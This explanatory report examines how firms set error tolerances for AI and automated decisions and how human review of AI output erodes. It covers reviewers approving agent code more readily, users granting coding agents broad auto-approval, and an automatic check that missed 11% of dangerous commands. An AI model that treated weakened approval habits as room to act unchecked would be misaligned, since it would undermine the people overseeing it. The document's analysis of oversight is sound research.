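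Meta uses a numerical risk score, along with other checks, to decide which code changes qualify for automated review. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 50 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, the 1,000 flagged changes contain 30 of them and the other 9,000 contain 20. Unflagged changes are much safer on average, but they would still cause 40% of the incidents. Meta therefore sets a stricter limit by default, allowing automated review for only the safest 5% of changes written by people, and it always excludes certain financial code.

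For some automated changes, Meta relaxed the cut-off from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed by the system caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Much of that difference is expected because the system selects safe changes. They do not give separate incident rates for before and after the cut-off moved, so it is not possible to tell from these figures how much additional risk Meta accepted.

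Whoever controls the classification rules strongly influences the error rate. At the software company Ona, according to Stark, a platform team owns the classification tool, and changing its criteria requires approval from the head of product design and engineering. This prevents a team under deadline pressure from quietly redefining its work as low-risk. Replacing the AI model also counts as a policy change.

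None of these companies reports how often authors choose the wrong tier, but a calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 data-integrity changes contain a serious error, and human reviewers catch half of the errors they see. If people review every change, 25 errors escape. If a classifier wrongly lets 7% of the changes skip review, and those changes are as likely to be faulty as the rest, about 27 escape. If authors wrongly let 30% skip review, 32 or 33 escape.

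In this example, more errors escape because reviewers miss them than because a change was put in the wrong tier, even when authors choose tiers badly. Vercel's trial included one rollback that followed an incident. The model had labelled the change high-risk, and a human reviewer had approved it.

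## How do platforms, insurers and professional firms set the limit?

A software team that releases a bug usually has to fix it. When a social media platform removes a harmless post, the person who wrote it bears the loss. An insurer that wrongly rejects a claim may even save money. Mistakes by lawyers and consultants hurt the client first, but can also bring sanctions or a demand for a refund.

### What a confidence threshold trades away

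Moderation software scores each post on how likely it is to break the platform's rules, and the platform removes posts that score above a threshold. The table describes an invented day on which 10,000 of a million posts break the rules and the scores are accurate probabilities. Precision is the share of removed posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removes.

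| Threshold | Posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Violations left up | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,100 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 85% | 86% |
| 80% | 7,100 | 500 | 3,400 | 93% | 66% |
| 95% | 4,100 | 100 | 6,000 | 98% | 40% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% spares 1,000 harmless posts from removal but leaves up 2,000 more violations, or two for each harmless post spared. Raising it from 80% to 95% leaves up 6.5 more violations for each harmless post spared.

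A platform that sets a threshold is implicitly judging which mistake is worse. Of 20 posts that each score 95%, about 19 break the rules and one does not. A platform that leaves all 20 up treats one wrongful removal as at least as bad as 19 missed violations. That might be reasonable for mild insults, but few people would accept it for threats of violence, so a platform needs different thresholds for different rules. It can also use two thresholds, as described earlier, and have people judge the posts that score between them.

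### Meta's higher threshold

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that Facebook and Instagram would require "much higher confidence" before their filters removed content. The filters would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, and Meta would wait for users to report lesser ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*.

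Meta had been removing millions of posts a day, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Meta raised its thresholds, switched off some error-prone systems while it worked on them, and sometimes required several layers of review. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the drop at more than 75%.

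A platform can reduce its mistaken removals by removing less content, and Meta did remove less in many policy areas. Its first global figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct, were above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram (*Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025). By mid-2026 they were about 91% and 92% (*Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026), so roughly one removal in 11 or 12 was still wrong. Meta gives no separate precision figure for the United States, but suppose precision there rose from 85% to 91% while mistakes fell by 75%. Removals would then have fallen by about 58%, and much of the improvement would have come from removing less.

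Meta also reports that it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. That figure is much lower because it is a share of all posts, the vast majority of which Meta never removed. It can still mean many mistakes, since one in 1,000 of 200 billion posts is 200 million.

Meta publishes a measure of missed violations called prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating content. The table shows prevalence for violent and graphic content on Facebook. The later figures come partly from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

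| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06% to 0.07% | (before the new policy) |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19% to 0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15% to 0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
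| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20% to 0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta attributed a further rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and took steps to counter it. The increases in the first half of 2025 are what we would expect from the threshold table. Later increases are weak evidence about the threshold, because Meta changed how it measured prevalence and the events people were posting about changed. In most other categories, prevalence stayed about the same.

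Meta also relied more on users to find violating content. In early 2025, it found a smaller share of this content before anyone reported it, so it more often acted only after someone had seen a post and complained.

Human labelers decide what counts as a mistake. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people relabel a sample of removed posts, sometimes with a second reviewer, and a third to settle disagreements. The precision score therefore measures whether Meta followed its own rules but doesn't assess the rules themselves.

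### What do the published error rates mean?

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. A standard template, first applied to the second half of 2025, has fields for accuracy, precision and recall. For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the figures from eight large platforms.

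| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

As with melanoma, high accuracy means little when violations are rare, so Facebook could report 100% accuracy and still miss almost half of them.

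The recall figures may not be comparable. TikTok's 93.8% matches the share of violating content that, according to Social Media Today, its automated systems acted on without human review. If TikTok used that share as its recall, the figure leaves out violations that nobody found. Different definitions might also explain why YouTube's recall is close to zero for users' posts but almost 100% for ads.

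The accuracy figures are also hard to compare. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025 and 91.8% for the second half, when it used the new template. The software may have become less accurate, or TikTok may have calculated the figure differently.

The law requires figures for each official language, since software that works well in English may fail in Maltese. Trujillo and colleagues also found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported the figures by country instead, and that Pinterest provided no breakdown.

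Even a highly precise automated system makes many mistakes on a large platform. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). If 97.6% of those automated removals were correct, as in the previous six months, about 2.3 million were wrong.

### A limit that appeals could test

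The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. Independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Neither percentage is the error rate for all moderation decisions, because users are more likely to appeal decisions they think are wrong.

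Reversals can still show that a platform has missed its target. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, point out that each genuine reversal is a wrongful removal that the platform has admitted. The total number of wrongful removals must be at least as large:

share of removals that were wrong ≥ genuine reversals ÷ all removals

Suppose a platform aims for at most 3% of its removals to be wrong, and it reverses 47,000 of a million removals. At least 4.7% then appear to have been wrong, so the platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistaken or made for other reasons, such as goodwill. This test works even if few people appeal, because more appeals could only raise the minimum.

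A small number of reversals on appeal, like a lack of incident reports, is weak evidence that a platform is doing well, partly because the platform may reject good appeals. Reversals are a valid test only if they concern the removals that the target covers and the reviewers apply the original rules to the original evidence.

The main obstacle is that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose how accurate they were, but not to set or disclose a target, so there may be no published target to compare the reversals with. The Act also doesn't define "accuracy". If a platform defined it as the share of decisions that were not overturned, it could improve its score by granting fewer appeals. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish a target in advance, though they acknowledge that a platform might then choose an easy one.

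### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Insurers also reverse some decisions on appeal, but a patient who does not appeal has to pay the bill. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation of the US health insurer by the news organization ProPublica, used internal documents and interviews with former executives to describe a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The software flagged claims in which the treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, and one former doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit."

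Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of work, whereas spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the reviews must have caught almost none of the errors, even though a doctor had signed every denial. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal, so it would not have learned of most of its mistakes from appeals.

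Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as simple sorting technology that does not use AI, and said the system helped it pay doctors faster for common, relatively inexpensive procedures. It also said that PxDx did not deny anyone care, because the review took place after treatment. That timing matters medically, but a patient who has already had the test may still owe hundreds of dollars for it.

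Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) had six named plaintiffs. In late March 2025 a federal judge in California let some claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go forward, partly because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). The judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). He also accepted Cigna's evidence that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

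Two named plaintiffs remain after another left the case, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. In a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed on 24 August, both sides asked for more time to gather evidence and argue over whether the case can proceed as a class action. By then, no court had decided whether Cigna's reviews were unlawful.

Appeal figures from a similar suit against UnitedHealth are easy to misread. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) responds to viral posts about an AI with a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs based that number on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, at least 0.18% of denials were wrong. The true rate could be far higher, but it can't be calculated from the appeals.

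### Laws that require a clinician's judgment

Several states have since passed laws on who may deny a claim. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Insurers may use AI in the process, but the decision must take into account the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review such denials, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

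These laws let an insurer's software approve claims by itself but require a clinician to deny them. This is a sensible way to limit checking, because the insurer already has a financial reason to prevent wrongful approvals, which it pays for. It has less reason to prevent wrongful denials, which harm the patient.

The laws do not set a minimum review time or a maximum error rate. A doctor would probably have to open the file to comply, but might need to spend only 30 seconds on it. To find out whether the reviews work, a regulator would have to ask independent doctors to review a sample of denied claims. State insurance laws also generally do not cover employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, so many patients lack this protection.

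### Why lawyers have to check every citation

Lawyers have a stricter rule for invented citations. New York's court system adopted a model rule, in effect since June 2026, that judges can choose to use. Under it, anyone who files a document written with AI must carefully review it and independently ensure that it contains no invented cases or statutes. The filer certifies by signing that the review took place, and the court can impose sanctions if it did not.

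Checking every citation makes sense because it takes little time and an invented case can do great damage. If a brief has 40 citations and each has a 1% chance of being invented, there is a 33% chance that at least one is. Looking up all 40, at three minutes each, takes two hours, which is worthwhile if each invented citation would take more than five hours to deal with. A lawyer who has to explain one to a judge will probably lose more time than that, and the client may lose the case. Fabricated citations still reach courts regularly, as the trackers described earlier show.

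Looking up a cited case shows whether it exists, but not whether it supports the argument. *From Process to Evidence* describes a test of systems that check citations in legal briefs. The systems reliably caught citations to nonexistent cases but did poorly when a brief misrepresented a real one. The most sensitive system found 83% of the errors, but most of its warnings were false alarms.

For other work, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, says that how much a lawyer should check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. This resembles the break-even rule, but lawyers seldom know the error rate. *From Process to Evidence* warns that a lawyer who has found a tool reliable for summarizing short documents might wrongly assume that it can also draft arguments from hundreds of pages.

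The paper therefore recommends a separate limit for each task. A lawyer could tolerate more fabricated citations in a rough research memo than in a court brief, provided someone checks them before using the memo. New York's courts have set one such limit for their own judges and staff by declaring general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal research and writing. They treat translation and transcription as less sensitive.

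Courts accept a measured error rate in document review, where software searches a fixed collection for files relevant to a case. For more than a decade, lawyers have relied on labeled random samples to estimate what share of the relevant files the software found. Both sides may accept a search that misses 5% of the relevant emails, but no judge would accept a similar rate of invented cases in a brief.

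### Policies and practice

A written policy does not ensure that anyone checks. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which a federal court in Mississippi decided in June 2026, a law firm required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them filed documents with invented material. The court ordered that lawyer to take courses on AI. *From Process to Evidence* attributes such failures partly to policies that do not specify how much verification a task needs. That criticism is fair for complicated legal analysis but less convincing for invented cases, which a lawyer can detect by looking them up.

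In a survey that the paper cites, nearly half of respondents from law firms reported having no AI policy, and most had received no training in generative AI. In another survey, 83% of leaders of corporate legal departments could not measure whether their spending on AI was working.

Clients can ask a consulting firm for their money back over a false citation, though no equivalent of a court can punish the firm for it. The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. After the government published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that do not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model, and agreed to refund the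 final installment of its fee.

The original report listed 141 sources. Looking them all up at ten minutes each would have taken about 24 hours, a small expense on a contract of that size. The failure also cost more than the refund, because Deloitte and the government spent time on corrections and Deloitte may have lost business. The government said the report's recommendations had not changed, but readers had less reason to trust them once they knew that some of the evidence was invented.

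### How much AI output do companies review?

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024. Among respondents whose organizations used generative AI, 27% said employees reviewed all of its output before use, and about as many said employees reviewed 20% or less. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were more likely than others to say that employees reviewed everything.

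The survey is more than two years old, and companies now use AI for far more work. Respondents also estimated for their whole organization, and those in large companies may not know what other departments do. They reported how much of the output employees review, but not how carefully, so a company where employees glance at every draft would count as reviewing everything, as would one where they check every figure against its source. Low answers are easier to interpret, because employees who review a random 20% of the output can catch at most about 20% of the errors.

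## Does review shrink as volume grows?

The McKinsey survey describes one month in 2024, so it can't show whether companies check less as they use AI more. Records from software teams are more useful because they cover months or years. They suggest that, with experience, people approve AI-written code more readily and leave fewer comments per line. The records conflict on whether more code now skips review altogether. None of them shows how many errors the code contained before review, so it's hard to say whether the lighter review was justified.

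### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Reviewers have limited time, a constraint that Naito writes as V × L ≤ C. When the work no longer fits into that time, they have to skip some of it or read it faster.

Suppose an AI system produces 100 drafts a week, five of them contain an error, and reviewers catch four of the five. The team then doubles its output without adding reviewers, who can now read only half of the drafts. They still catch about four errors a week, but there are now ten, so the share they catch falls from 80% to 40%.

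| | 100 drafts | 200 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 5 | 10 |
| Share of all errors caught | 80% | 40% |
| Errors the team sees | 4 | 4 |
| Errors that escape | 1 | 6 |

The team corrects four errors a week before and after the change, so its manager has no reason to think anything is wrong, even though six times as many errors now get past review. A manager who divided corrections by drafts would see the correction rate fall from 4% to 2% and might conclude that the AI had become twice as accurate.

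If reviewers read all 200 drafts in half the time, about 4.5 errors would escape instead of six. On Lijo's detection curve, reviewers who catch 80% of errors in the full time would catch 55% in half the time. The team would also see more corrections than before, which might alert the manager.

A better model may not make up for the lost review. If the draft error rate halved to 2.5% as volume doubled, the 200 drafts would contain five errors, and reviewers who caught 40% would miss three. Missed errors would return to one a week only if the draft error rate fell to about 0.8%, a sixth of the original.

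Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Naito shows that if the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the workload eventually overtakes capacity. With 30% annual growth and no later hiring, doubling the number of reviewers gives an organization only 2.6 years before the workload catches up. Slowing the growth to 15% would extend that to five years.

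Naito describes the constraint as an untested hypothesis about institutions and applies it to places where anyone can submit work, such as courts and patent offices. A company, by contrast, can decide to produce fewer drafts. But in many software teams, the people who start AI agents don't review the results, so they may add to the review queue without experiencing the delay.

### Patent examiners with less time

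Patent offices provide good evidence of what reviewers do when they have less time per item. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) covers 1.4 million US applications that examiners finished between 2002 and 2012. With each promotion, an examiner gets roughly 10% to 15% less time per application. For applications in artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at a junior grade to 23.4 at a senior one.

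As the time patent examiners had for each application fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications for obviousness. Those rejections take especially long to prepare because the examiner may have to piece together several earlier documents. By law, an examiner who cannot give a reason for rejecting an application must grant it, so running out of time makes approval more likely.

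Promoted examiners are also more experienced, and perhaps experience makes people lenient. Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of experience from the effect of having less time because examiners with the same number of years in the job are not always at the same grade. They followed individual examiners through their promotions and found that grant rates rose when promotions cut their review time. The longer an examiner then stayed at one grade, the lower the grant rate became, whereas it would have risen if experience alone made examiners lenient. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners may gradually learn to work within the shorter allowance.

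It is harder to show that the additional patents were mistakes. Owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less, which suggests lower quality but doesn't prove that any particular patent was invalid. The last promotions also give examiners more authority to sign without a supervisor, but the earlier ones do not. Even so, this evidence is much stronger than that in most studies of AI review, because the office usually assigns applications to examiners at random within a technical field.

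The study predates AI drafting, which may now be adding to examiners' workload. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI.

### Three reasons to check less

Reviewers may check less because they justifiably trust the AI more. The break-even rule recommends less checking when errors become rarer. But even if the rate of escaped errors stays level, as it does in Lijo's model, an organization that produced twice as many drafts would let through twice as many errors.

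Reviewers may also want to check carefully but lack the time, like the promoted patent examiners. Others may have the time but pay less attention after many uneventful reviews, which is called habituation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests for approval can wear people down until they approve by reflex, long before any error causes visible harm.

A whole group can drift in a similar way. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, which the design did not allow for. Because those shuttles returned safely, engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Similarly, a software team that requires a colleague to read every change might skip the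 rule to meet one deadline. Nothing breaks, and six months later new employees learn that a quick glance is normal.

These explanations make different predictions.

| | Justified trust | Lack of time | Habituation or normalization of deviance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | Have become rarer | May be as common as before | May be as common as before |
| Where checking falls | On work with a good record | Wherever the queue is long | After long runs without trouble, even when the queue is short |
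| If reviewers get more time | Little change | Checking recovers | Little change |
| Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | Level or falling | Rising, unless the drafts improve | Rising, unless the drafts improve |

An organization can't test these predictions with a log of corrections. In the example below, reviewers corrected 40 errors per 1,000 drafts last year and 20 this year. The rate could have fallen because the AI improved or because the reviewers got worse.

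| | Last year | This year, if the AI improved | This year, if review weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft error rate | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Corrections per 1,000 drafts | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | 10 | 5 | 30 |

More than one explanation can be true at once, and one can lead to another. A team that is short of time reads less and therefore finds fewer errors. It may then take the lower count as evidence that the AI has improved, and read even less. This can happen even when everyone is reasoning sensibly from the numbers they have.

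### Do reviewers become more lenient?

*Habituation at the Gate* by Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) is the most direct study of individual reviewers. It uses about seven months of 2025 records from public software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents, and analyzed their 11,429 reviews in order.

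| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, approval rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This may be the better estimate of how much a typical reviewer changed, because the latest tenth of reviews may come mostly from people who had done many. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

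In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of AI-written changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, so a general rise in leniency doesn't explain the increase. The size of the AI's changes stayed about the same, so shorter changes don't explain it either. The two rates could also have diverged because developers started giving agents the easy jobs and keeping the difficult ones.

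Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The researchers argue that the drop in comments points to habituation, since people whose trust was justified would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. That argument is weak because a reviewer who follows the break-even rule should inspect less closely when errors become rarer, and better code gives even an equally careful reader less to comment on.

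Among people who reviewed code from several agents, approval rose by between 8.7 and 9.8 points for Copilot, Devin and Codex. That looks more like a change in the reviewers than an improvement in one product. However, hardly any of these people had reviewed code from two agents often enough for a direct comparison, and all the agents could have improved together.

Reviews also took longer to arrive. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That interval includes time when the request is in a queue or the reviewer is asleep, so the increase doesn't rule out habituation, as it might if reviewers had spent the extra hours reading. Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had growing backlogs and spent less time on active inspection, though the study had no record of reading time. A backlog would also support the explanation that reviewers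 lacked time.

### Is more code skipping review?

Yu and colleagues studied reviews that took place. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a review took place at all and found the opposite trend. In its sample of public projects, more than half of the merged AI-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to 14%, about the same as for human-written ones. Developers seem to have merged the agents' work unchecked at first, then begun reviewing it about as often as human work.

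This is good evidence that review doesn't always decline as AI use grows. Reviewers may still have become more lenient, though, because a team can review more of its changes while reading each one less carefully. If the share of changes reviewed rises from 50% to 86%, reviewers could go from catching 70% of the errors in the changes they review to catching 41%, and the team would still catch about the same share of its errors overall.

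The comparison also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In the same study, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the AI-written pull requests, while the equivalent figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues consider both definitions defensible. A developer who didn't write the code may well notice its faults, but one who gave the agent a mistaken instruction will probably overlook the resulting error.

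Other evidence suggests that review has become less thorough. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the projects were producing more code while people commented less on each line. Comments were far rarer on code from automated accounts that run fleets of agents. Comments are a rough measure of review, since an attentive reader may have nothing to add, but some developers say they read less. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

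Reviewers may lose skill as well as time. Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, found in experiments that developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse at reading and debugging code. A reviewer who needs ten minutes to find an error that used to take five will catch fewer errors in an hour.

### Faros' two datasets

Faros, which sells software for measuring and managing AI-assisted engineering, has published two sets of figures. *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, it compares the two quarters in which the fewest developers used AI with the two in which the most did. A later article, *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), covers the most recent 12 months for a similar number of developers and teams. It presents its results as an update of the earlier ones but does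 not describe the comparison again.

| Change with greater AI use | Earlier dataset | Later dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Merges without any review | +31.3% | +76.3% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% | +71.8% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% | +43.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% | +125.4% |

In the later dataset, merges without review increased more than before, but the risk of an incident from each change rose only slightly. Monthly incidents still more than doubled because teams were merging many more changes.

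Faros reports a 76.3% increase in merges without review but does not give the share of merges that went unreviewed. If the 76.3% is an increase in that share, then review coverage declined, and a share of 10%, for example, would have risen to about 18%. If it is an increase in the number of unreviewed merges, their share would have fallen by about a tenth, because the later dataset's two incident figures imply that the total number of pull requests roughly doubled.

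The earlier incident figures are harder to reconcile. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% while monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, which would require the number of pull requests to have fallen by more than half. But Faros reports that each developer merged 16.2% more of them. The figures may come from different groups of companies, since not every company records every measure. The drop from 242.7% to 14.5% may be due as much to how Faros calculated the figures as to safer code.

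A more basic limit of the design is that AI use generally rose over time, so comparing low and high use also means comparing earlier and later months. Reorganizations, new products and changes in how teams record incidents could affect the result. Faros also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It argues that companies should fix the problem at the point where AI writes the code instead of adding reviewers, and it sells tools to do that.

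Some of the evidence from Faros suggests that review increased. In the earlier dataset, the average pull request received 25% more comments, and the median time in review was more than five times as long. Faros believes that reviewers were working harder to repair poor code. But the average pull request was also 51% larger, so comments per line fell by roughly 17%, and AI reviewers commented on some of the changes and may have written some of the additional comments. Time in review also includes waiting, as it does in the study by Yu and colleagues, so a change that sits untouched for two days and then gets ten minutes of attention counts as two days in review.

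### From approving every step to watching

People can approve fewer actions without reducing oversight. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 used it in more than 40%.

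Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic attributes the difference to a change in how people supervise. Users who approve each command can prevent a mistake by refusing it, so they have little need to interrupt, while users who let the agent run have to watch and step in.

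This could be sensible. A user who no longer has to approve 40 harmless commands may have more attention for the overall direction of the work. Anthropic's records of its own staff are also some evidence that the trust is justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times people intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

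However, the rise in interruptions does not show that users caught as many errors as before. Interruptions would rise somewhat even if users were no more vigilant, because users now interrupt the agent in cases where they would once have refused an action. Many interruptions also have little to do with mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

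Monitoring an agent works only if someone is watching at the right moment. A person can interrupt an agent halfway through rewriting a file, but interrupting it is too late for an email it has already sent. Approval in advance protects against errors in actions that nobody can undo.

Approval in advance has its own weakness, since users may approve requests with little scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run an individual action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Most of the individual actions were probably harmless, so the high approval rate is not necessarily a bad sign. Users evidently still objected to some things, and perhaps saved their attention for decisions that seemed to matter.

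Anthropic also had a research company test 1,053 paid testers by changing one request in each session to a dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The AI model did not become safer during the session, so that can't explain the drop. Anyone who read the command could see it was dangerous, though after 50 harmless requests the testers might reasonably have expected the next to be harmless too.

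These are some of the clearest figures on habituation, though the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic published them to promote an automatic check that replaces most approvals. Willison, an independent software developer, agrees that people tire of confirming actions but notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that lets it run some commands without their approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command, and the share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A person working alone is free to choose this setting, but in a company whose policy requires employees to approve each command, using it would be a good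 example of the normalization of deviance.

### What people notice about their own checking

People often know that they are checking less. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, most of them students. They said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake and when the AI had been right before. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

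The interviews contain examples of all three explanations. Several participants deliberately saved their effort for important work, in line with the break-even rule. Another accepted lower quality when rushed, and someone else said that when very busy they might not realize they had stopped paying attention. One participant became careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

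Dissanayake and colleagues then tested whether such a shock has a lasting effect. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent that sometimes made a mistake. Some mistakes caused a visible test failure. Others were silent, meaning the code passed the tests but broke a written requirement. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent mistakes with a result, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five.

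Participants fixed 50% of silent mistakes that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 9.1% when there was one correct task in between. If that difference is real, one correct task was enough to undo the warning. But the 9.1% represents one fix in 11 tasks by six people, and overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it doesn't establish how quickly vigilance fades.

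Participants also improved over the six tasks. They fixed 27.8% of silent mistakes in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They may have learned from those results or become used to the tasks.

The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator than their confidence of whether they fixed a silent mistake. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed one and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Fixing a mistake takes time, so this difference doesn't prove that slower reading finds more mistakes. The weaker link with confidence suggests that managers would learn little by asking reviewers how sure they are.

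### What companies say about their rules

Surveys can show changes in organizations' official rules that records of individual reviews cannot. In JumpCloud's July 2026 report, *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who's Governing Them?*, 25% of 800 IT leaders in the United States and Britain said their organizations required human review before an AI agent took a high-risk action, down from 40% six months earlier. The share that allowed agents to act without any human review rose from 11% to 26%.

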